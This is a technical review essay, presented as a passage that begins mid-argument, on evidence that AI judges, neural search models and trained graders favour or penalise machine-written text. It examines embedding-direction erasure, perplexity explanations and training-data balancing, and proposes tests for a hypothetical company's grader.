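Xu and colleagues claim only that their directions are sufficient to change scores, not that judges normally use them. For studying judging and authorship, their experiment is mainly useful as an example of how to run the controls.

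### How far has anyone shown that recognition causes preference?

Recognition causes self-preference only if a judge detects its own authorship from the text and rates the text higher as a result. The label experiments are good evidence that a belief about authorship can change a score. The synonym experiment suggests that small stylistic traces affect both recognition and preference. But nobody in these studies changed a judge's internal authorship signal while it was judging unlabelled text, so the causal link between recognition and self-preference remains unproven.

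Recognition probably contributes to self-preference in some judges, but the evidence that shared beliefs and standards also contribute is at least as good. They explain why paraphrasing made the bias worse, and they could explain why a judge approves its own faulty code.

A better experiment would first estimate a direction for authorship from texts of known origin, without using the judge's verdicts. The judge's texts and those by other models would need to be similar in quality and perplexity and support the same conclusions. The researchers would then erase or patch this direction while the judge compared new pairs, with its own text first in half of them. If recognition causes the bias, the judge's unjustified preferences should shrink much more than after random edits of the same size, and its justified preferences should mostly remain.

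Even a positive result would answer only part of the hypothetical company's question. A grader that favours its own writing could still mark down reports by other models, and one that penalises machine-written text in general might treat its own no better. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues that compared AI-written and human-written clinical answers. The judges tended to prefer the AI-written answers, but this preference seemed to depend more on length and wording than on whether the judges could tell which answers were AI-written. In one experiment, long answers still scored well when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

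## Do search models rank machine-written text higher because of such a signal?

Many search engines compare meanings instead of matching words. A language model called an encoder turns each passage into a single list of numbers, its embedding, and turns the query into another. The relevance score for query q and passage d is

s(q, d) = h_q · h_d

where h_q and h_d are the two embeddings. The engine returns the passages with the highest scores. In 2024, Sunhao Dai and colleagues reported that such models tend to rank passages rewritten by a language model above the human-written originals, even though the content is the same. They called this source bias.

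Tracing a signal to a judgment is easier in a search model than in an AI judge, because the search model computes its score from the embedding with only a multiplication. No later layers can rebuild a signal that has been erased from the embedding.

In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) make the fullest attempt to trace it. They tested 13 search models on 14 datasets containing both human-written passages and Llama 2's rewrites of them. To measure bias, they gave the top five results weights of 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39, then subtracted the machine-written share of the total weight from the human-written share. The result ranges from 1, if all five passages are human-written, to −1, if all are machine-written. A bias of −0.10 means machine-written passages hold 55% of the weight.

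### The preference comes with relevance training

Five of the models were trained on relevance labels. Their training data paired each query with a passage that people had marked as relevant and with others that were treated as irrelevant. All five were biased towards machine-written text on all 14 datasets, although nine of the 70 results were not statistically significant. The other eight models showed no common pattern, and one had a bias of +0.642 on a dataset of climate claims.

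These groups of models differ in other ways too. Huang and colleagues therefore took the three models that had trained without relevance labels and trained them on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with labelled passages. On MS MARCO's own passages, the bias of one model, Contriever, fell from +0.280 to +0.012, so the human-written share of the weight dropped from 64% to about 51%. Averaging over all 14 datasets gives these results:

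| Model | Average bias before | Average bias after | Datasets where it moved towards machine text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +0.019 | −0.066 | 11 |
| E5 (unsupervised version) | −0.020 | −0.107 | 10 |
| SimCSE | +0.167 | −0.089 | 13 |

The researchers say that relevance training consistently shifted all three models towards machine-written text, but in 8 of the 42 cases the shift went the other way. In all eight, the model already favoured machine-written text, and training weakened that preference. Relevance training therefore seems to pull models towards a moderate preference for machine-written text, whatever they preferred before.

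Training on MS MARCO doesn't always have this effect. The finished version of E5 was also trained on MS MARCO, among other data (Xion and Nejdl, 2026, *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*), yet it favoured human-written text on 10 of the 14 datasets in the tests by Huang and colleagues.

Length explains part of the preference. Llama 2's rewrites were usually shorter than the originals, and search models often favour short passages. When the researchers had another model write versions longer than the originals, the average bias of the five relevance-trained models shrank from about −0.105 to −0.047. The preference remained on most datasets, so length can't be the whole cause, but it matters more than the researchers suggest in their summary.

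### How training could teach it

Relevance training raises the scores of relevant passages and lowers those of irrelevant ones. For the usual training objective, the best possible score is

s*(q, d) = log[p_rel(d | q) / p_irr(d | q)] + C(q)

where p_rel and p_irr are the probabilities of drawing passage d as a relevant or an irrelevant example for query q, and C(q) is the same for every passage. The formula rewards anything that helps to tell the two groups apart, including style.

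Suppose, among passages with the same content, 60% of the relevant examples are in polished prose and only 40% of the irrelevant ones are. Polished prose then adds log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, to the optimal score, and plain prose subtracts 0.41. A model that learns this does better in training, but it will also score a machine's polished rewrite higher than a plain original.

Huang and colleagues found such differences in MS MARCO. The passages marked relevant had lower perplexity than the rest of the collection, by 0.21 standard deviations, and used slightly rarer words. Machine-written passages differed from human-written ones in the same two ways, with a perplexity gap of 0.27 standard deviations. These differences are small, and perplexity explained at most about 0.1% of the variation in the relevance-trained models' scores across about 57.6 million query-passage pairs.

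Because these two measures capture so little, the researchers also compared two directions in the embeddings. The source direction is the difference between the mean embeddings of machine-written passages and their human-written originals. The relevance direction is the difference between the mean embeddings of relevant and irrelevant passages. The researchers took each irrelevant passage from the top ten results of a keyword search for the same query, to keep its topic similar to that of the relevant passage.

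The source direction was similar across datasets and search models, and it usually pointed partly the same way as the relevance direction. The cosines between the two were mostly above 0.108, which random directions in 768 dimensions almost never reach. For one model, DRAGON, the researchers also reversed the differences in randomly chosen pairs and recalculated the directions 1,000 times. None of the recalculations matched the real alignment.

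The change from rewriting a single passage aligns only weakly with the average direction. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the cosine between the two averaged 0.15, and for one passage it was −0.22. At a cosine of 0.15, the average direction accounts for about 2% of the change's squared length. But rewriting shifts most passages slightly the same way along this direction, so the shift can still affect rankings.

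### Erasing the source direction

If n is the source direction scaled to length 1, erasing it from a passage's embedding changes the score to

s′(q, d) = h_q · h_d − (h_d · n)(h_q · n)

The last term is the direction's contribution to the score. Suppose a query has a component of 0.5 along n, a human-written passage has a component of 1, and its machine-written version has a component of 3. The direction adds 0.5 to the human-written passage's score and 1.5 to the machine-written version's, giving the latter an advantage of 1, which erasure removes. If the query had no component along n, the direction would not affect the scores, however well it separated human-written from machine-written passages.

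Huang and colleagues estimated n for each dataset from 1,100 matched pairs in the other datasets, then erased it from the passages. The table shows how much of the average bias remained. The last column averages the size of the bias, regardless of which source it favours.

| Search model | Five main datasets | All 14 datasets | All 14, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 10% | 13% | 39% |
| coCondenser | 52% | 53% | 54% |
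| DRAGON | 67% | 68% | 67% |
| RetroMAE | 48% | 39% | 44% |
| TAS-B | 65% | 62% | 62% |

ANCE's result looks much better than it is because biases in opposite directions cancel out in the average. On SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, erasure changed ANCE's bias from −0.025 to +0.095, replacing a small preference for machine-written text with a larger one for human-written text.

The researchers repeated the test with passages by a newer model, Qwen3 32B. Erasure reduced the bias in 23 of 25 combinations of dataset and search model, and the two exceptions had almost no bias to begin with. They describe this as transfer to another generator, but they also say they reran the whole procedure. If that included estimating n from Qwen's passages, the result is a successful replication rather than transfer.

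Researchers built the steering vectors for AI judges from the judges' own verdicts, so those vectors could simply represent a preference for one text over another. This experiment avoids that problem because the direction comes only from whether a human or a machine wrote each passage. Erasing the direction reduces the bias, which is good evidence that these models' rankings depend on something that separates machine-written from human-written text.

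Perhaps n does not represent authorship in general. Llama 2's rewrites were usually shorter, so n could partly represent length. Estimating n from pairs of equal length would test this.

The researchers also don't report erasing other directions for comparison, such as random ones or ones for length or topic.

More seriously, the paper doesn't report how well the models found relevant passages after the erasure. Because n points partly the same way as the relevance direction, erasing it could also remove information the models need.

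Nothing can restore the erased component, so the remaining bias must come from other parts of the embeddings. Some of it may be source information that n missed, because the researchers estimated n on other datasets and individual passages vary so much. Even removing the exact average difference for a dataset would equalise only the average scores of the two sources, so a bias could remain among the five top-ranked passages.

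Some of the remaining preference may also be justified, because a rewrite can state an answer more clearly than the original and so match the query better. People checked a sample of Llama 2's rewrites and found that they kept the meaning, but passages with the same meaning can still differ in how directly they answer a question.

### Adding a shift to real images

Another way to test a direction is to add it to human-made items, as Xu, Deng and colleagues did in *Invisible Relevance Bias* (2023), a study of image search. For each real photograph, they generated an image from its captions. People judged the generated image more relevant to the caption in only 12% to 14% of cases, but most of the search models tended to rank generated images higher.

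The researchers measured the bias as

Relative Δ = 2(H − M)/(H + M) × 100%

H is the model's accuracy when only human-made items count as correct, and M is its accuracy when only machine-made items do. Negative values mean machine-made items rank higher.

They then trained a second version of one search model to stop favouring generated images, and recorded how each generated image's embedding changed. These changes were similar for images of very different things. When the researchers reversed the changes and added them to the embeddings of real photographs in the original model, the real photographs ranked higher, and Relative Δ for the top result went from −10.35 to +17.85.

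Xu and colleagues conclude that generated images carry extra information, perhaps something like a watermark, that raises their scores. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they trained the second model specifically to lower the scores of generated images. Reversing that model's changes should therefore raise an image's score whether or not the shift is related to how the image was made. The source direction for text avoids this confound. A fairer test would use a direction estimated only from pairs of real and generated images.

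### Changing what the model learns from

If search models learn to prefer machine-written text because relevant and irrelevant training examples differ in style, removing that difference should weaken the preference. Huang and colleagues tested this by training BERT on MS MARCO with different sets of irrelevant passages. They measured accuracy with NDCG@5, which is higher when relevant passages rank closer to the top and equals 1 for a perfect ranking.

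| Irrelevant passages used in training | Average bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Passages marked relevant to other queries | −0.023 | 0.475 |
| The same, plus one similar passage from the whole collection | −0.097 | 0.493 |
| Only the similar passage from the whole collection | −0.109 | 0.487 |
| A similar passage from among those marked relevant to other queries | −0.023 | 0.478 |

In the first version, every passage was relevant to some query, so a "relevant-looking" style couldn't help the model. The bias was about a fifth as large as in the third version, where irrelevant passages came from the whole collection.

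The first version also had an easier task, because passages relevant to other queries are usually about other topics. To control for this in the last version, the researchers used a keyword search to find irrelevant passages that resembled a good answer, but searched only among passages marked relevant to other queries. The bias stayed at −0.023, so it seems to depend on the difference in style, not the difficulty of the examples.

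This is stronger evidence about the cause than the comparison between finished models, because the model, the queries and the training method were the same. However, the first version still had a bias of −0.182 on a set of biomedical passages about COVID-19. The experiment also shows where the preference comes from, but not that the source direction carries it. It would help to know whether the source and relevance directions are less alike in the models with little bias.

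Xion and Nejdl changed the source of the training text instead. They trained four search models on MS MARCO, on human-written passages that answer questions (a dataset called NQ320K) or on Llama 2's rewrites of those passages. They also measured Relative Δ, and although their printed formula leaves out the factor of 2, their tables include it. For example, they give −47.0 for accuracies of 15.3 and 24.7, while the printed formula would give −23.5. These are their results for the top result on NQ320K:

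| Search model | No relevance training | MS MARCO | Human-written NQ320K | Machine-written NQ320K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | +51.0 | −17.2 | +43.7 | −5.7 |
| Contriever | +17.7 | −22.6 | +96.4 | −49.7 |
| AugTriever, first version | −95.6 | +7.4 | +46.4 | +16.1 |
| AugTriever, second version | −91.3 | −5.3 | +32.6 | −3.6 |

Every model favoured machine-written text more after training on the rewrites than after training on the originals. The same was true on SciFact, so the result held in all eight comparisons. Both training sets had the same queries and passage content, so the models must have learned something about how the passages were written.

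Xion and Nejdl overstate their findings when they say that training on machine-written text induces a pronounced preference for it. On NQ320K, only Contriever had a large preference for machine-written text after training. Both AugTriever models strongly favoured it before training on the rewrites, which nearly eliminated the preference in one and reversed it in the other.

Similarly, their claim that MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings towards machine-written text holds in only five of their eight cases. Some of the figures are also unreliable because the trained models had become very poor at searching. On SciFact, which has 300 test queries, one AugTriever model put the relevant human-written passage first for about 9 queries and the machine-written one first for about 20. The large Relative Δ of −75.9 is therefore based on only about 29 queries.

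The two studies' results also differ for questions answered from Wikipedia. Huang and colleagues tested a model trained only on Natural Questions, the source of NQ320K, and found that it preferred machine-written text on every dataset, with an average bias of −0.263. In the table above, training on the human-written NQ320K passages had the opposite effect. One possible reason is that Xion and Nejdl trained and tested their models on the same collection, so the models may have learned to favour its style. The choice of irrelevant passages could also matter, as it did for BERT.

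Image search shows a similar effect. As Xu and colleagues replaced more of the real training images with generated ones, the model's preference for generated images grew. If search engines train on whatever people find through them, a small preference could reinforce itself.

### Is predictable text the cause?

In *Perplexity-Trap* (2025), Wang, Dai and colleagues argue that search models built on pretrained language models give higher scores to passages with low perplexity. Machine-written passages usually have lower perplexity, so they rank higher.

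They first had Llama 2 rewrite passages at several temperatures, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. Lower temperatures produced more predictable text, which ANCE scored higher. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was stronger than −0.8 on all three datasets. Human raters found little difference in quality between texts written at different temperatures, but temperature may also change length, vocabulary and sentence structure, so perplexity isn't the only possible explanation for the higher scores.

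To isolate the effect of perplexity, Wang and colleagues used a two-stage regression. The first stage predicts a passage's perplexity from its source alone. The second predicts its relevance score from that predicted perplexity. With only two sources, the estimated effect reduces to

β = (average machine score − average human score) / (average machine perplexity − average human perplexity)

Suppose machine-written passages score 0.1 higher and have a perplexity 4 points lower. Then β is −0.025, and the method attributes the whole difference in scores to perplexity. If the machine-written passages had scored higher only because they were shorter, β would still be −0.025. The method assumes that a passage's source affects its score only through perplexity, which is the claim in dispute. Even with this assumption, the estimates were negative and statistically significant in only 10 of 18 cases.

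Wang and colleagues also argue mathematically that, under certain assumptions, changing an embedding in a way that makes a passage more predictable raises its relevance score. The assumptions are strong. One is that, after relevance training, the encoder is an exact inverse of the part of the language model that turns embeddings back into words.

Finally, they subtract the estimated effect from each score:

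corrected score = original score − β × perplexity

Because β is usually negative, the correction gives passages with high perplexity a bonus. It reduced the preference for machine-written text in most cases, usually with a small loss of accuracy, but it often overcorrected. On one dataset, ANCE's Relative Δ went from −21 to +35, which is a preference for human-written text. Even a successful correction wouldn't prove that perplexity caused the original preference. Human-written text has higher perplexity on average, so the bonus would offset a preference for machine-written text whatever its cause.

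Xion and Nejdl tested more directly whether lower perplexity leads to higher relevance scores. They measured perplexity with the search model's own encoder, after reattaching BERT's word-prediction layer, and checked whether the lower-perplexity passage in each matched pair also had the higher relevance score. If perplexity drove the scores, this should have happened in well over half of the pairs. For Contriever on SciFact, it happened in 42.2% of pairs before relevance training and 46.1% afterwards, even though the trained model favoured machine-written text.

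This result weakens the perplexity explanation, at least for Contriever, but the measurement may be poor because nobody had trained the word-prediction layer to work with the altered encoder. Wang and colleagues had also found their smallest effects in Contriever, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

The models without relevance training are better evidence against perplexity as a built-in cause. Huang and colleagues found that machine-written passages had lower average perplexity in every collection they tested, so a model that generally favours predictable text should have favoured them in every collection. But SimCSE, built from BERT without relevance labels, favoured human-written passages on 13 of the 14 datasets.

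Perplexity could still be one of the cues that models learn in relevance training, since the relevant passages in MS MARCO are more predictable than the rest. Huang and colleagues compared their erasure with the perplexity correction on five search models. Erasure left 51% of the bias on average and the correction left 65%, but most of that difference came from ANCE. The two methods differed by less than two percentage points for three of the other four models. Correcting for perplexity, a single number computed from the text, thus worked nearly as well as erasing a direction estimated from the embeddings, although neither method removed most of the bias in all five models.

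## How can these tests be applied to a grader trained on model-written examples?

The hypothetical company's grader was trained on an archive in which nine out of ten machine-written reports are flawed. Researchers have found that some classifiers trained on similar data penalise machine-written text, so the company has good reason to run all the tests.

### Classifiers that learned the source

The closest real case comes from fake news. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained five small language models, each in two sizes, to tell real articles from fake ones. The training data had real articles by people, fake articles by people and fake articles by ChatGPT, but no real articles by ChatGPT. The researchers then had ChatGPT paraphrase real articles and tested the detectors on those too. On celebrity news,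 the larger RoBERTa model labelled these shares correctly:

| | Real | Fake |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 80.9% | 78.0% |
| Machine-written | 24.2% | 99.9% |

The ten detectors classified between 24% and 60% of the paraphrased real articles correctly across both datasets. Two of the researchers compared samples and rated the paraphrases about as readable and believable as the originals, so poor writing can't easily explain the low accuracy.

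Fake-news detectors don't always classify machine-written prose as fake. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (Das and Dodge, 2025) found that detectors were worse at catching fake news after a language model had paraphrased it. The training labels may therefore determine the direction of the bias, although the two studies weren't designed to be compared.

Similar problems can arise in reward models, which are graders whose scores are used to train another model. Some developers label answers from a strong source as good and answers from a weaker model as bad, so the label depends only on the source. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) does this on purpose by training a critic to tell expert answers from a model's own.

 

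Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, argue that a reward model trained to prefer a strong source's answers over a weaker one's can learn the strong source's verbs and formatting instead of quality. They trained one reward model on good answers from GPT-4 and bad answers from a small model. They trained a second on answers from the small model alone, using those written after it was fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers as the good ones and those written before as the bad ones. The second reward model was better at picking the best of several answers. This fits their argument, but its training text was also more like the answers it had to rank, so GPT-4's verbs and formatting may not explain the whole difference.

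In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied judges that predict which of two model-written descriptions of the emotions in a video people will prefer. Descriptions won between 32% and 79% of their comparisons, depending on which model wrote them. Fine-tuned judges with 7 billion parameters scored about 67 out of 100, while a simple classifier that saw only the descriptions' lengths and the names of the models that wrote them scored 66. When people preferred the description from the less successful model, the fine-tuned judges still chose the other one in 63% to 80% of pairs. Some of those pairs may be mislabeled, because each preference came from one person, and a judge that assessed quality correctly would also disagree with a wrong label.

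In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), one model wrote the preferred answers in each training set and another wrote the rejected ones. The two groups were easy to tell apart by style. The paper links this shortcut to worse results in models trained on the pairs, but the evidence is correlational.

A short literature search in October 2026 found no study that ran the whole sequence of tests, from matched pairs to interventions on activations, on a grader trained on expert marks. The sequence below combines methods that researchers have used separately.

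### Measuring the gap

The company needs three sets of reports that don't overlap: a balanced set, built with the 2×2 design, to find the source direction; matched pairs to measure the gap in marks; and another balanced set, with expert marks, to check accuracy. If the company found the direction and measured its effect on the same reports, the effect would look larger than it is.

The gap is how much higher the grader marks the human-written version than the machine-written one, averaged over all pairs. Experts who don't know the source should also mark both versions. If the grader marks the machine-written versions 0.8 points lower on average and the experts mark them 0.3 points lower, only the 0.5-point difference needs explaining.

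Suppose the company has 200 pairs, and the experts give the two versions equal marks on average, but the grader's average marks differ by 0.8 points out of ten. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the grader's gap is 2/√200, or about 0.14, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

The archive isn't necessarily the cause, because a grader can have such a gap without training on machine-written text. *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation* (2023) tested essay scorers trained only on human-written essays. Some of the older types gave human-written text considerably higher scores than text by GPT models. A grader's starting model can matter too. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models lean slightly towards answers from the model they were built from. One of the judges that Yang and colleagues tested picked the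 usually more successful model in 64% of the contrary pairs before it had seen any of the labels.

The company should therefore prompt its starting model to mark the same pairs and measure the gap. That model may use the ten-point scale differently, so a fairer comparison is a second grader, trained from the same model on the same number of reports, but on a set in which quality doesn't depend on source. If the second grader has a gap of 0.2 points, the archive's mix of reports probably accounts for about 0.6 of the original 0.8.

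Comparing probes before and after training is less informative. The starting model probably already represents whether text is machine-written, so training could make the grader's marks depend on that representation without making it easier for a probe to detect.

### Where to intervene

The company next uses the difference in means to fit the source direction on its balanced set. It then checks on held-out reports that the direction separates the sources within each level of quality. It must still decide where to erase the direction.

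Many graders compute the mark as u·h + b, where h is the last token's final activation. Let d be the average difference between the two versions' activations at that point. The gap is then u·d. Erasing the direction of d leaves an average difference of

d − (d·n)n = 0, where n = d/‖d‖

so the gap disappears, whatever caused it. This would happen even if the machine-written versions were simply worse. With a direction estimated from other reports, the gap wouldn't vanish exactly, but the same problem remains.

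Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, edit reward models at this last step. This is a convenient way to correct a score, but it is poorly suited to finding out why the score was biased. To find that out, the company should instead erase the direction at the report's own tokens, in several middle layers, and let the later layers compute the score.

The test should also edit the grader's activations on the human-written versions in two ways. Steering adds the difference that naturally occurs between activations on machine-written and human-written text. Patching replaces the component that encodes the text's source with the same component from the machine-written partner. If the grader penalises the signal of machine authorship, both edits should lower the marks. The controls are edits of the same size along random directions and along directions for length or topic.

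The last check compares the edited grader's marks with the experts' in each of the four combinations of source and quality. If the grader had relied on source, erasure should most improve its marks on sound machine-written reports and flawed human-written ones, where relying on source leads to the wrong mark. Erasure may also make the grader too lenient on flawed machine-written reports, which it had marked down partly because of their source.

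### How much of the gap runs through the signal?

The company can summarise the erasure test as a share:

share = 1 − (gap after erasure / gap before)

Suppose erasing the source direction reduces the gap from 0.8 to 0.5 points, and erasing a random direction reduces it to 0.78. The share of the gap removed is 1 − 0.5/0.8, or 37.5%, for the source direction and 2.5% for the random one. The company should repeat the calculation with many random directions, and resample its pairs to see how much the share varies.

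For the search models that Huang and colleagues tested, the edit removed between 33% and 90% of the average bias on the five main datasets, depending on the model. The share can exceed 100% if the edit reverses the bias. For ANCE on Natural Questions, the bias went from −0.042 to +0.003, a share of about 107%. The company should therefore always report the gaps before and after the edit along with the share.

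A share of 37.5% doesn't mean that the signal causes 37.5% of the gap and other things cause the rest. Suppose machine-written versions differ from human-written ones in two signals, s for source and f for formatting. Both are 0 for human-written versions and 1 for machine-written ones, and erasing a signal sets it to 0. Each of these three graders has a gap of 0.8:

| How the grader deducts points | Gap after erasing s | Share from erasure | Deduction after patching s into the human-written version | Share from patching |
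|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 for each signal | 0.4 | 50% | 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.8 only if both are present | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.8 if either is present | 0.8 | 0% | 0.8 | 100% |

In the second grader, erasing formatting would also give a share of 100%, so the two shares would add up to 200%. In the third, erasing either signal alone would give a share of 0%, although erasing both would close the gap.

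Statisticians study this problem with causal mediation analysis, which Jesse Vig and colleagues applied to language models in 2020. The deduction after patching is the indirect effect, which runs through the signal. The gap that remains when the signal is held at its human-written value is the direct effect. The two effects add up to the whole gap when the signals contribute separately, as in the first grader, but not necessarily when they interact. The company should calculate the share both ways. If the results differ a lot, no single percentage describes the grader.

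### Calibrating the tests on planted cues

A share of 37.5% is also hard to interpret without knowing what share the test would give for a grader that relied entirely on source. To find out, the company can train such a grader on a balanced set of reports, labeling every machine-written report "flawed" and every human-written one "sound" regardless of quality, so that only source predicts the label. It can then train a second grader on the same reports with their true labels, which source does not help predict.

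The tests should find a large gap in the first grader, and erasing the source direction should change its marks a lot. In the second grader, they should find little or no gap, and the erasure should change the marks about as little as comparable control edits do. For the second grader, the company should compare changes in points, because the share of the gap that erasure removes is meaningless when the gap is close to zero.

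Suppose erasure removes only 40% of the gap in the planted grader. That grader's whole gap comes from source by design, so erasure must be missing more than half of the effect. The real grader's 37.5% would then be close to the highest share the test can detect, and source might explain almost all of its gap. If erasure removed 95% of the planted grader's gap, the same 37.5% would suggest that much of the real grader's gap comes from something else.

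Intermediate cases would make the calibration more useful. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) planted a style cue at different strengths in questions about people. A question about a given profession used a fixed template with probability ρ and a random one otherwise. Most methods for detecting a model's false answers got worse as ρ rose. If the company assigned sources to reports in this way, source and quality would agree in (1 + ρ)/2 of cases. Its archive, where they agree 90% of the time, corresponds to ρ = 0.8. Training graders at ρ = 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1 would show how weak a dependence the tests can detect.

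Planted cues may still differ from natural ones. Slocum and colleagues planted false claims in Llama and found that it internally represented the ones contradicting basic knowledge differently from genuine knowledge. A grader that learns an absurd rule, such as failing excellent reports, might likewise represent it differently from a bias picked up by accident. The intermediate graders, trained on true labels, reduce this risk.

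### Reading the results

The probe column in this table refers to a probe fitted and tested on balanced data. Erasure counts as having an effect only if that effect is clearly larger than the effects of the controls.

| Probe | Gap in marks | Erasure | What it suggests | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Yes | Shrinks the gap | The marks depend on something along the source direction | Check for confounds by patching and by erasing length and quality, then choose a remedy |
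| Succeeds | Yes | No effect | The gap comes from something else, or erasure missed copies of the signal | Refit the probe after erasure and compare with the planted grader |
| Succeeds | No | No effect | The signal is present but has no visible average effect | Check sound, flawed and borderline reports separately |
| Succeeds | No | Creates a gap | Two effects had cancelled out, or the edit damaged the quality signal | Check accuracy in all four cells |
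| Fails | Yes | Not yet possible | The probe looked in the wrong place or missed a nonlinear signal, or the pairs differ in quality | Probe the last token, patch whole activations and have experts re-mark the pairs |
| Fails | No | Not yet possible | There is no evidence that the grader uses source | Confirm that the same tests succeed on the planted grader |

If the grader has a gap that the source direction doesn't explain, the company can look for the cue in the text. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model proposes surface patterns that a classifier might rely on, each with a small program that checks whether a text contains the pattern. Editing the texts then shows whether the pattern changes the classifier's answer. The company could also have one model paraphrase both versions of every pair. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) used paraphrasing to check that reward models weren't relying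 on wording, and the models' preferences persisted. If paraphrasing removed the grader's gap, wording would be the likely cause, provided the paraphrases kept the original flaws.

### Balancing, rewriting or erasing

Balancing the training data addresses the cause of the problem and has the best evidence. When Su and colleagues added paraphrased real articles to the training data, accuracy on machine-written real news rose from 24–60% to 88–97%. Accuracy on human-written fake news also rose in 19 of 20 comparisons.

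However, the improvement may be partly due to a new shortcut. ChatGPT wrote the fake articles from a title and a description but produced the real ones by paraphrasing complete articles, so a detector could have learned to tell invented text from reworded text. The company would run the same risk if it produced sound machine-written reports by rewriting experts' work and flawed ones from scratch, so it should produce both the same way.

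To balance the archive, the company could add 400 sound machine-written reports and remove 400 of the sound human-written ones. That would leave 450 sound and 450 flawed reports by the model, and 50 of each by experts, so source would no longer predict the label. Adding the machine-written reports alone wouldn't be enough, because half of the machine-written reports would then be flawed, compared with a tenth of the human-written ones.

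If new reports are too expensive, the company can give more weight to the rare combinations. For all four combinations to count equally, each report in a rare combination needs nine times the weight of one in a common combination. The 1,000 reports then provide about as much statistical information as 360 equally weighted ones. Weighting may also have little effect on a large model that trains until it fits every report.

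Rewriting can remove differences in style without requiring new content. One model could rewrite the whole archive, but the grader would then learn only from machine-written prose and might do worse on experts' reports. *Under the Surface* (2024) found that training classifiers only on machine-written text, instead of human text, tended to reduce accuracy more when the two kinds of text differed more. Rewriting can also change the correct label, as *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) warns. For example, it might repair the flaw that made a report fail.

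A more targeted approach is to have a model add or repair one flaw and change nothing else. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains reward models on machine-written variants like these, which change one attribute that determines quality. If the same model writes both the sound and the flawed version, the grader can't use general style to tell them apart. Experts would still need to check a sample, because the model may also change other things.

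Erasing the source direction takes the least effort of the remedies and needs no retraining, but it's less reliable. Fein and colleagues used this method to reduce reward models' biases about length and expressions of uncertainty, without a significant loss of accuracy on a general benchmark. But the company's problem is closer to sensitivity to particular models' writing styles, which they class among the biases that resist simple linear removal.

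Erasure can also remove information about quality. *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality* (2020) found that detectors of machine-written text could predict the language quality of web pages better than a classifier trained to find spam. Su and colleagues saw a related drawback when they removed text features that differed between human-written and machine-written fake news. On celebrity news, a logistic regression's accuracy on human-written fakes rose from 47% to 54%, but its overall accuracy fell from 74% to 71%. On their smaller dataset of political news, overall accuracy barely changed.

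The company should therefore retrain on balanced data if it can, and use erasure mainly as a stopgap for a grader that it can't retrain yet. Either way, it should then repeat the tests, including on reports from a model that wrote none of the training data, and check that the gap hasn't reversed. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, penalised long answers even when they were correct.
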